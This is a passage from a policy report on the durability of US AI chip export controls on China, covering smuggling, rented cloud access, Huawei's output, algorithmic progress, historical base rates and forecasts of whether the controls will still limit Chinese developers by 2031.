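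The bill would also apply the Export Control Reform Act's exemptions from the usual procedure and court review. If BIS wrote weak regulations or granted too many exceptions, outside groups would find it hard to sue. Congress could hold hearings or pass another law, but it would mostly have to rely on the officials whose discretion the bill is meant to limit.

### Waivers and non-enforcement

When a statute allows waivers, presidents can use them to undo its effect while the law stays unchanged. In 1990, after the Chinese government violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests, Congress barred exports of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets unless the president found that a waiver was in the national interest. Presidents Bush and Clinton repeatedly granted waivers, and China launched American-built satellites throughout the decade.

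A president can also decline to enforce a law that has no suitable waiver. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended that order several times. Apple and Google had removed the app from their stores, but restored it in February 2025 after the government assured them in writing that it would not penalise them. The app was still available when a joint venture took over its American business in January 2026.

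Chip exporters might be more cautious about relying on a president's assurance that they will not be prosecuted. Shipping restricted chips without a licence is an offence that prosecutors can usually pursue for five years, long enough for a new administration to take office. The next president might not honour the assurance. A president who wanted to allow sales would probably find it safer to use whatever discretion the statute left, such as the power to change the thresholds.

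### Is it the form or the support behind it?

Controls in statutes may last longer partly because only popular controls become statutes. A bill that can win 60 votes in the Senate usually has more support than a rule written by a few officials. If the rule is repealed sooner, the cause may be its weaker support rather than its legal form.

The history of the chip bills fits this explanation. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. A year later, after the midterm elections and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, such restrictions were close to passing. They would also cost Nvidia less than before. Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced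 chips. Congress may be about to write into law a restriction that Nvidia, its main opponent, has partly stopped fighting.

The satellite law provides similar evidence. It contained both a ban on China and a requirement for allies. When Congress loosened the law in 2013, it kept the ban, which had broad support, and dropped the requirement, which no longer did.

The statute probably kept the satellite controls in place for about three years after their political support had weakened, so support doesn't fully explain how long they lasted. In June 2009 the House voted to let the president loosen the controls, and that summer the Obama administration was starting a wider effort to relax export controls. Officials could have changed an ordinary BIS rule within months, but the statute prevented them from loosening the satellite controls until January 2013. The three-year estimate is rough, comes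 from one case, and assumes the administration would have acted promptly if the law had allowed it.

Three extra years would help a five-year safety plan, but the same delay can keep an outdated control in place. The satellite control stayed in force after the evidence had stopped supporting it, and a chip law with fixed thresholds could also become outdated. The Senate bill defines TPP as the export rules did on 1 January 2026. If chip designers found a way to build powerful systems that scored low on that measure, BIS could still add restrictions under its general powers, but the part of the policy that Congress had made hardest to change would cover the wrong chips.

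## Can a control stay in force and stop working?

Smuggling or an outdated threshold can undermine an act of Congress as easily as an agency rule. A control works if its target ends up with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market. Researchers instead estimate how much computing power China has obtained from each source. They usually count in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. Cottier and Bye (2026) rate Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

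### Chips diverted past the rules

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of it most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which together alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but each depends on a large guess. The first, for example, assumes that investigators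 and reporters had found between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips.

Diversion seems to have tripled from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's count of 169,000 chips for 2024 is close to the 140,000 that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated (CNAS 2025).

The growth in smuggling is evidence that chips were getting past the controls, but also that the controls were restricting supply. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth to tighter rules, such as the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, which gave buyers more reason to use smugglers. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers wouldn't pay if they could easily get the same computing power elsewhere.

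Figures for 2026 are less complete but point to a larger flow. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is roughly 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents, assuming that an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and a B200 about 2. It also finds at least $11 billion of suspect trade in public statistics for 2026 alone. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit suggest that many of the machines contained AI chips.

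The leak may now be shrinking. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, after BIS issued its November rule, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. A government can sometimes restore a weakened control by enforcing it, but restoring a control is harder after it has been repealed.

### Rented access abroad

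Renting chips was mostly legal until November 2026, so smuggling estimates never included it, and it is the hardest of the four pressures to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that some 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent. China can have rented at most that many, and probably rented far fewer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses rented chips unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was still mapping the practice.

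The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China's rented computing power abroad is equivalent to 1 million H100 chips this year and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Over the same period, China's total from all sources would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, with rented chips accounting for over 40 percent of the growth.

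IFP made that forecast before the November rule. If the rule held rented access at 1 million and Chinese companies found no replacement, the total for 2027 would be 7 million, a fifth below the forecast, and China's computing power would still grow by half.

The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. This is one company's forecast, and Moonshot has an interest in how others see the restrictions. But the company was short of computing power even before the rule. According to Tom's Hardware, it suspended new subscriptions after launching its Kimi K3 model, saying it wanted to save capacity for existing members.

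### Chinese chip production

If China could make enough good chips itself, the American controls would stop mattering, however well officials enforced them. It is still far from doing so. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's because it makes about a quarter as many chips and each is much weaker.

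The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made memory of this type. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind, and most of the rest depend on a stockpile of foreign memory that Chinese companies built before the December 2024 controls and will probably exhaust this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes would raise the 2028 figure to about 11 percent.

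The chip shortage already affects Huawei's customers. Shilov (2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply. TechNode (2026) reports that the developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. DeepSeek intends to run its models on these chips but currently has no plans to train on them. When it tried to train an earlier model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The controls therefore seem to limit training models more than running them, though Huawei says a chip designed for training will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

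Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the three largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on Horinger's roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many chips that would support. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

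According to Epoch AI's data, the largest AI data centre in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size two years later. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow by only about three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents, by early 2028.

Export controls don't explain the whole gap. BOFIT (2026), a weekly review from the Bank of Finland's research institute, cites an estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres last year as Chinese companies did. The controls caused part of that difference, since companies can't spend money on chips they aren't allowed to buy, but American companies also have more money to spend.

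Huawei's percentages also don't show how much its output could grow in absolute terms. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year alone, around three or four times IFP's estimate of what all of China has today. Nvidia's 2028 output would still be about seven times larger. In this scenario, a plan that needs China to stay below, say, 10 million H100-equivalents would fail by 2030 at the latest, even if the American rules didn't change.

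### Why a fixed threshold ages

The fourth pressure is better algorithms. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, and these methods spread quickly. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan says that DeepSeek developed a version of the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another that uses less computing power, and that other Chinese developers, such as Z.ai, then adopted it.

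Suppose the computing power needed for some capability halves every year. After five years, a developer needs one thirty-second of the original amount, or about 3 percent. To keep the capability out of reach, a government would have to lower its limit on computing power by the same factor over those five years.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Their data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so the estimate is only a rough guide to current progress or to progress in more dangerous skills.

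The November rule limits rented computing power to the equivalent of about 760 H200s. To see what these rates could mean, suppose a dangerous system takes three months to train on 76,000 H200s today, a hundred times the limit.

| Time for the needed computing power to halve | H200s needed after five years | Time until 760 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | About 20 | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | About 420 | 4.4 years |
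| 12 months | About 2,400 | 6.6 years |
| 14 months | About 3,900 | 7.8 years |

With a halving time of eight months, the limit would stop covering this system before a five-year plan ended. A developer could reach that point sooner by training for longer than three months.

Faster chips give businesses a reason to ask officials to raise a limit on computing power, as happened with supercomputers, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If officials raised the limit to spare ordinary customers, it would become obsolete as a safety measure sooner.

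Followers can also catch up by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CNAS (2026) argues that this lets Chinese developers improve faster than they could alone, while saving their scarce chips for other work. China has rejected American accusations that its developers use distillation aggressively and maliciously. Distillation doesn't help anyone take the lead, because it requires a better model to learn from.

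According to IFP, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, which gives an idea of the combined effect. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts the US lead at six to nine months.

### What the gap in total computing power still limits

A short lag between the best models doesn't show that the controls have failed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is its computing power, which is about nine times as large, rather than its few months' lead in research. A country with more chips can run more experiments at once and, as AI systems take over research, more AI researchers. It can then put more AI workers into the economy and, if necessary, the military.

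A country that matches a rival's best model can still fall further behind, in relative terms, in the computing power it has left. Suppose one country has 9 units of computing power and another has 1, and each spends half a unit on training an equally good model. The first then has 8.5 units left for experiments and users and the second has 0.5, so the ratio between them rises from 9 to 17.

However, American computing power is divided among competing companies, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its own. In the same example, if four companies split the 9 units equally and each trains its own model, each has 1.75 units left, only 3.5 times what a single Chinese project would have.

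The gap may also do less than it seems to limit how many people use Chinese models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. When a developer publishes a model's weights, companies elsewhere can run it on their own Nvidia chips, so China doesn't need to supply the computing power. A shortage of chips in China does limit its developers' experiments, and it also limits the services they can run themselves, as Moonshot's customers found.

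The largest threat to this advantage in the next few years is probably a decision to sell AI chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 (CFR). IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power made in 2026 as China, and that sales of Nvidia's older chips would significantly reduce that lead. Both organisations favour strict controls, but their conclusion is consistent with Epoch AI's lower estimates of Huawei's output.

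### Delay and prevention

A control can prevent its target from ever getting a capability, or only delay it. Limits on computing power can usually only delay access, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. These limits work best at the frontier, where a new capability takes more chips than most developers can get. A few years later, the same capability may take a small fraction of that number.

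The length of the delay depends on how far short the rival is of the computing power it needs. The next table illustrates this, again assuming that the computing power needed halves every year. Without a control, the rival's computing power doubles every year, close to the growth IFP forecasts for China. The control in this example is very strict and stops that growth completely.

| Rival's computing power today | Time to reach the capability without the control | With the control | Delay |
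|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of what it needs | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| One-hundredth | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| One-thousandth | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |

Even this unrealistically strict control only doubles the waiting time. Real controls would add less delay because they let through smuggled, rented and domestically made chips. Distillation would shorten both waits. The table also shows why controls add the most delay when governments adopt them early, while the rival is still far short.

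A safety plan that relies on delay is useful only from when the leading developers reach a capability until others do. Suppose American developers build a system in January 2027 that can find serious flaws in most software. With a lag of six and a half months, Chinese developers would have a similar system by mid-July. If tighter controls doubled the lag, that date would move to February 2028, and a plan to repair the most important software first would have 13 months instead of six and a half, which might be enough. But a plan that depended on hostile hackers never getting such a system would fail either way, soon after the first Chinese developer to build one published its weights.

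Controls can delay rivals again with each new capability, as long as the frontier keeps advancing and the controls remain effective. The outcome is less clear if the leading developers pause for a year to make their systems safer. Rivals six and a half months behind could catch up and pass them. But rivals who rely on distillation would have no better model to learn from, and those short of chips might be unable to go much further alone. The leaders have never paused for that long, so this is untested.

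## Estimating how long AI restrictions will last

US controls on supercomputer exports stayed in force through the 1990s while officials raised the limit almost a thousandfold, so a forecast of whether a control will "last" can mean several things. For the US chip controls on China, a safety planner needs to ask three questions:

- Will the United States still require a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China?
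- Will the controls have gone without a substantial loosening?
- Will they still limit Chinese AI developers?

A substantial loosening here means any decision that lets Chinese companies lawfully get much more computing power than the rules of early December 2026 allow. It could be a repeal, a higher threshold or an announcement that the rules won't be enforced. The controls count as still limiting developers if they delay the strongest Chinese models by at least a few months. The estimates below are this report's own, for one, three and five years ahead (December 2027, 2029 and 2031).

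### Turning past cases into yearly rates

The historical results come as half-lives, average lifetimes and counts of changes. Converting each to a yearly rate, the average number of endings or loosenings per year, makes them comparable. If the rate is constant, the chance of no ending or loosening over a given period is e^(−rate × years), where e is about 2.718. A rate of 0.03 means roughly a 3 percent chance of an ending each year. At higher rates, the yearly chance is noticeably lower than the rate because some years have more than one event.

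The effect of winning a close state referendum has a half-life of about 50 years. Five years is a tenth of a half-life, so the chance that the effect lasts that long is 0.5^0.1, or 93 percent.

Felbermayr and colleagues found an average duration of nine years for sanctions that governments imposed in the 1960s and have since lifted. If such sanctions end at a constant rate, that rate is 1/9, or about 0.11 a year, and each has a 57 percent chance (e^(−5/9)) of lasting at least five years.

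The US government revised its supercomputer threshold seven times in about nine years, or 0.78 times a year. At that rate, it would make an average of 1.56 revisions in two years, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−1.56), or 79 percent.

The next table adds three more rates. The last column gives the chance of five years without the event in question.

| Past cases | Result used | Events per year | Five years without one |
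|---|---|---|---|
| Close referendums | Half-life of 50 years | 0.014 | 93% |
| Executive orders | 11% revoked during the next presidential term | 0.029 | 86% |
| Economic sanctions | Average life of 9 years | 0.11 | 57% |
| Cold War embargo list | Three cuts of about a third in 45 years | 0.067 | 72% |
| Supercomputer thresholds, retreats only | Two in 9 years | 0.22 | 33% |
| Supercomputer thresholds, all revisions | Seven in 9 years | 0.78 | 2% |

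Each of these is only a rough proxy for chip controls. The referendum half-life overstates the risk of repeal, because it also reflects rejected policies that passed later. But it doesn't capture foreign pressure, since no foreign government was trying to get the adopted policies removed. Many executive orders are trivial, and the embargo list is a single case. Counting the 1996 and 2002 supercomputer changes as retreats depends on a judgement about which increases went further than technology required.

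The sanctions figure depends heavily on the decade. Sanctions from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, and using them would raise the five-year figure to at least 68 percent. Using those from the 2010s would lower it to 16 percent, mainly because few of the longer ones have had time to end. A check that accounts for sanctions that haven't ended supports the middle figure. Caetano and co-authors studied 539 sanctions that began between 1994 and 2018, of which 177 were still running at the end of that period. If the sanctions had started at a steady pace and ended at a rate of one-ninth a year, about 182 would still have been running.

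All of these conversions assume a constant rate, but real changes tend to cluster. Five of the seven supercomputer revisions came in the 30 months from July 1999 to January 2002. One reason, given in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), is that the Clinton administration had promised in July 1999 to review the limits every six months. In this case the assumption causes little error over two years, since about 79 percent of the two-year periods within those nine years contain at least one revision, the same as the formula gives. Over shorter periods, though, a planner who sees one loosening should expect more to follow soon.

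### Adding the record since 2022

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to combine the short history of the AI chip controls with the older cases. They treat each past reversal rate as a possible true rate for the chip controls and give it a starting weight. They then multiply that weight by the probability of what has happened to the controls so far if that rate were correct. Rates that fit this evidence better gain weight relative to the others.

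In the 50 months since October 2022, the government has substantially loosened its controls on chip sales to China twice, for the H20 in July 2025 and for H200-class chips in January 2026. At a rate of 0.22 a year, the expected number of such changes in 50 months is 0.93. The chance of exactly two is 0.93² ÷ 2 × e^(−0.93), or 17 percent.

The starting weights below are judgements. Supercomputer retreats get half the weight because they involved the same agency and a similar kind of threshold. The embargo list gets a quarter because it was also meant to deny technology to a rival. The full count of supercomputer revisions gets the other quarter, in case officials raise chip thresholds as routinely as they raised supercomputer thresholds.

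| Guess about the loosening rate | Starting weight | Chance of two loosenings in 50 months | Weight × chance | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo list, 0.067 a year | 25% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Supercomputer retreats, 0.22 a year | 50% | 17.0% | 8.5% | 59% |
| All supercomputer revisions, 0.78 a year | 25% | 20.6% | 5.1% | 36% |

The products add up to 14.4 percent, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights. Averaging the three guesses with these weights gives a 69 percent chance of no substantial loosening within one year, 38 percent within three and 24 percent within five.

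This calculation treats the H20 and H200 decisions as independent, but they were not. The same president made both within six months, after lobbying by the same company and during the same trade rivalry. Once officials had accepted the argument for selling the H20, they probably found it easier to accept it for the H200. Counting the two decisions as one event raises the estimates to 79, 52 and 37 percent. The truth is probably in between, so the central estimates use the midpoints: 74, 45 and 30 percent.

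The estimate depends even more on which events are counted. Adding the unenforced Diffusion Rule and the suspended subsidiaries rule would bring the number of loosenings to four and cut the five-year figure to 6 percent. The count excludes them because the first mostly affected other countries and the second covered much more than chips. A plan that depends on those rules should use the figure that includes them.

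The same method can estimate whether any licence requirement will remain. Executive orders get half the starting weight, because BIS can end its rules about as easily as a president can revoke an order. Referendums and sanctions get a quarter each. Sanctions would get more, but many end because the target complies, which isn't possible here. The basic requirement has lasted 50 months, which was less likely under the sanctions rate than under the others, so the weight on sanctions falls from 25 to 19 percent. The resulting chance that a licence requirement remains is 96 percent after one year, 89 percent after three and 83 percent after five.

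### Will the controls still limit Chinese developers?

There is no usable historical rate for this question, because nobody records when a control stops having an effect. The estimate has to combine the first two answers with a judgement about how well the controls would work in each case.

| Time ahead | Chance they limit developers if not loosened | Chance if loosened but still in force | Overall |
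|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 95% | 75% | 87% |
| Three years | 85% | 55% | 63% |
| Five years | 75% | 40% | 44% |

After five years, the controls have a 30 percent chance of remaining without substantial loosening and a further 53 percent chance of remaining in a looser form. The overall figure is therefore 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.53 × 0.40, or 44 percent.

The chances in the second column are high because Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay far behind Nvidia for several years. They fall over time because the targets of controls adapt. Felbermayr and colleagues cite research in which trade sanctions on Iran raised its output in some farm sectors by up to 30 percent. Chips are much harder to replace than crops, but Chinese factories may eventually make substitutes. Metaculus' *By Dec 31, 2030, will China impose new export controls* (2025) lists a related forecast, a 90 percent chance that before 2033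 a Chinese factory will be using extreme ultraviolet lithography for volume production, the technique ASML's best machines use to make the most advanced chips. If the forecast is right, the controls could lose much of their effect soon after the five-year period ends.

A loosened American control may still have some effect, and China's government can also restrict imports of the chips that the US now allows. Nvidia said in mid-November that it had stopped shipping its licensed H200s to China amid Beijing's import restrictions, according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). Those restrictions can keep Chinese developers short of chips even when the American rules don't. But Beijing could lift them at any time, so a safety plan shouldn't rely on them.

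### The combined estimate

The central estimates are below, with ranges in brackets.

| Question | December 2027 | December 2029 | December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a licence requirement remain? | 96% (90–99) | 89% (75–96) | 83% (65–94) |
| Have the controls avoided a substantial loosening? | 74% (55–85) | 45% (25–65) | 30% (15–50) |
| Do they still limit Chinese developers? | 87% (75–95) | 63% (40–80) | 44% (20–65) |

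The ranges are also judgements, and they are wider than changing the weights alone would justify because the historical cases could all be misleading in the same direction. None of them involved a technology advancing as fast as AI. The figures are given to the nearest percentage point only because the arithmetic produces them that way, and a difference between 44 and 47 percent should not change anyone's plans.

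Other people would choose different weights, so the next table shows how the five-year estimates change under two alternatives. The "longer-lasting" alternative gives half the starting weight to referendums and to the embargo list. The "shorter-lived" alternative gives half to sanctions and to the full count of supercomputer revisions. In both cases, the middle guess gets 40 percent and the remaining guess gets 10 percent.

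| Assumptions | Licence requirement remains | No substantial loosening | Still limit developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 83% | 30% | 44% |
| Longer-lasting history | 88% | 40% | 49% |
| Shorter-lived history | 75% | 22% | 38% |
| Controls work better (90% and 60%) | 83% | 30% | 59% |
| Controls work worse (50% and 20%) | 83% | 30% | 26% |

Changing the assumption about how well the controls will work moves the last column by more than thirty points, compared with only about ten for changing the historical data. Better estimates of smuggling, rented access and Chinese chip output would therefore improve the forecast more than another dataset of old policies.

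### Why a plan has to multiply conditions

Suppose a plan works only if, in five years, the control exists, officials enforce it, and it leaves Chinese developers short of computing power. Each condition can fail even if the ones before it hold. The chance that all three hold is the chance that the control exists, times the chance that officials enforce it if it exists, times the chance that it causes the shortage if they enforce it.

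Multiplying illustrative values of 83, 70 and 75 percent gives 44 percent. The second and third values are chosen to agree with the estimate above. Someone who looked only at the 83 percent would think the plan almost twice as safe as it is.

Estimates should account for enforcement separately because it can weaken without any change to the rules. BIS had lost 19 percent of its enforcement staff by April 2026, according to Prediction Hunt's *Chip Export Bills Drop to 32%*.

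Each chance after the first must be conditional on the earlier conditions being met. In this example, the overall chance that the control exists and officials enforce it is 58 percent, and the overall chance that it also works is 44 percent. Multiplying 83, 58 and 44 percent gives 21 percent, which is too low because it counts the risk of repeal three times and the risk of weak enforcement twice. People who list many conditions for a plan often make this mistake, and it can make a reasonable plan look hopeless.

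The odds are worse for a plan that also needs the controls to avoid any substantial loosening. Its chance is about 23 percent over five years (0.30 × 0.75) but 70 percent over one year (0.74 × 0.95), so finishing the control-dependent work early improves the odds considerably.

### Public forecasts and market prices

Most public forecasts on chip controls look a few months ahead, and few look five years ahead. In October 2025, the popular forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about further US restrictions on China's access to semiconductors, *By 2031, will at least two new significant regulatory actions* (2025), but it attracted no forecasts at first.

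Short-range questions have drawn more interest. About 1,800 people used Metaculus to forecast whether the US government would let China buy an Nvidia chip more advanced than the H200 by mid-March 2026, which it did not. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had a similar question on whether Nvidia would get permission to sell its Blackwell chips directly to China before May 2026, listed beside *US bans TSMC from selling advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies*. Bettors put the chance at 47 percent around December 2025, when President Trump had just announced the H200 sales, and at 11 percent by about February, after the licensing rule had kept a presumption of denial for faster chips. Because such forecasts can change this much in two months, they are of little use for predicting the next five years.

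Forecasters have also estimated whether controls would tighten, and a low chance of change in one year is compatible with a high chance over several. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, the crowd gave a 5 percent chance of new AI export controls taking effect between May and December 2025, and none that met the criteria did. The question excluded controls aimed at a single country or company, so it could easily have missed a restriction that mattered to China. In *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*, will_aldred (2024) asked about restrictions before 2025. Forecasters gave them a 1 percent chance. None came before the deadline, but BIS restricted remote access less than two years after it.

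Several markets have used real money, though often very little. One Polymarket contract let traders bet on whether the Trump administration would announce relief from AI export restrictions on China by 22 May 2026. Struct, a site that tracks such trades, recorded prices near 0.1 percent shortly before the deadline and a total volume of $41,000. Another contract, on the exchange Kalshi, lets traders bet on whether anyone will confirm the delivery of H200 chips to mainland China before 2027. Its price on 3 June was 65 percent, but only $5,300 had been traded, according to ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027*. Under Kalshi's rules, one delivered chip is enough and an export licence doesn't count, so the price is of almost no use to a planner estimating how much computing power China will get.

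Prediction market prices for AI chip legislation have moved a lot this year. On 22 April, Kalshi gave the Chip Security Act a 33 percent chance of becoming law in 2026, and Polymarket gave it 30 percent. By mid-May the price for chip export licensing legislation had fallen 13 points to 29 percent, according to Prediction Hunt's *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%*. That week the Commerce Department had withdrawn a proposed worldwide licensing framework. By early December congressional leaders were preparing to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The spring prices weren't necessarily wrong, since events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often, but traders could hardly have foreseen the Nvidia scandal that helped the bills advance.

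Even a busy prediction market can fail to predict a decision that one or two people make in private. Traders had put more than $11 million into three related contracts on whether Jensen Huang would return as Nvidia's chief executive. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11% on Sunday* that the price implied an 11 percent chance only hours before the company reinstated him. A president's decision to trade away a chip control would be similarly hard to predict.

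### What should change the estimate

| Event | Licence requirement remains | No substantial loosening | Still limit developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress writes chip thresholds into law | More likely | More likely until about mid-2028 | Slightly more likely |
| A trade deal includes chips | Little change | Much less likely | Less likely |
| A new president takes office in January 2029 | Slightly less likely | Less likely | Unclear |
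| A serious AI incident | More likely | Probably more likely | Little change |
| China's chip output jumps | Less likely | Less likely | Much less likely |

If the AI OVERWATCH Act becomes law with its fixed thresholds, the one-year chance of avoiding a substantial loosening should rise from 74 percent to perhaps 85 percent. Some risk would remain because officials could still approve more H200 sales or drop the data-centre rule. The five-year estimate should rise much less, since BIS could probably change the thresholds from mid-2028. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government had already denounced the plan to put the bills into the defence act. The two governments could therefore bargain over the bills even before officials apply them.

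President Trump has described a loosening that would fit this schedule. On 19 November 2026 he told Fox News in Shenzhen that in two or three years he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, "because they'll have something else" by then. If he waits two years, he will have only a few months to do it before his term ends in January 2029. Under the definition used here, this would be a substantial loosening, although he could reasonably call it an adjustment to newer technology.

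A change of party in 2029 may matter less than it has for other policies. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi before the two met in September, and Republicans wrote several of the current chip bills. The leadership effect in the sanctions data suggests that a new president is more likely to reopen the policy, but either party might tighten it. Morrison Foerster linked the November rule to predictions of intense oversight by Congress, and if that oversight fades, the controls are more likely to be loosened quietly.

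The number of chips that officials license is a better guide to how long restrictions will last than the number of rules they announce, so news of a new restriction is not enough to raise the estimate. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes documents showing that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies at about the time it restricted seven other Asian companies.

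A serious AI incident would probably make controls last longer, but its effect would depend on who seemed responsible. Governments might tighten limits on China after an accident involving a Chinese model. After one involving an American model, they might worry more about American developers, or even offer China chips in return for cooperation on safety.

Public beliefs about AI progress could matter almost as much. A piece published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that loosening the controls may be right if superintelligence isn't imminent, citing an apparent plateau in progress. AI has advanced quickly since then, which weakens that case. If progress slowed, the commercial argument for selling chips would become harder to resist.

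Recognising a jump in Chinese chip output takes care because estimates vary so much. Rhodium Group reported that US government sources put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 AI chips, while others projected 700,000 or more. Part of the difference came from chips that Huawei obtained from TSMC through intermediaries. A new estimate three times as high as the last one may therefore reflect a different method. Planners should look for physical signs of growth, such as China mass-producing its own high-bandwidth memory or Chinese developers training leading models on domestic chips.

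### How far the estimate applies to domestic AI rules

The method also works for rules that a government imposes on its own AI developers, but the numbers mostly don't apply. Foreign governments seldom bargain over such rules, so the sanctions rate should get little weight. The supercomputer rate applies only where a rule contains a technical threshold that officials must keep updating, such as the amount of computing power above which developers must report a training run.

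If executive orders get two-thirds of the weight and referendums one-third, a domestic rule has about an 89 percent chance of still existing after five years. This is probably too high for AI rules so far, since Colorado's legislators replaced their AI law before it took effect and the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. A forecast for a domestic rule should therefore start with the chance that the rule takes effect on time.

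Congress could also override state rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If a state law otherwise had an 89 percent chance of surviving, and Congress had a 30 percent chance of overriding it within five years, its overall chance of surviving would be 0.89 × 0.70, or 62 percent. An override would reverse the state law, but people in the state might be better protected if the federal rule was stronger.

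## Which safety plans depend on lasting compute controls

American chip controls have an estimated 44 percent chance of still limiting Chinese developers in December 2031. Some safety plans would fail without those controls, while others would hardly be affected because they rely on a different kind of limit.

Export controls limit a rival country, while domestic oversight, such as mandatory testing, limits the leading developers, most of which are American. A ban on selling Nvidia chips to China doesn't require any American company to test a model or delay a release.

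| Kind of plan | What has to last | For how long | Reliance on US chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a national lead | China's shortage of chips | One to four years | High |
| Legal duties above a training threshold | The law, and a threshold that still covers dangerous models | As long as developers build stronger models | Low |
| International agreement | A count of nearly all AI chips, and the members' consent | Ten years to several decades | Low to moderate |
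| Nonproliferation | Chip tracking and secure models worldwide | No fixed end | Moderate |
| Safeguards built into chips | A requirement on chip sellers, and officials who check | Until secured chips replace most older ones | Moderate |

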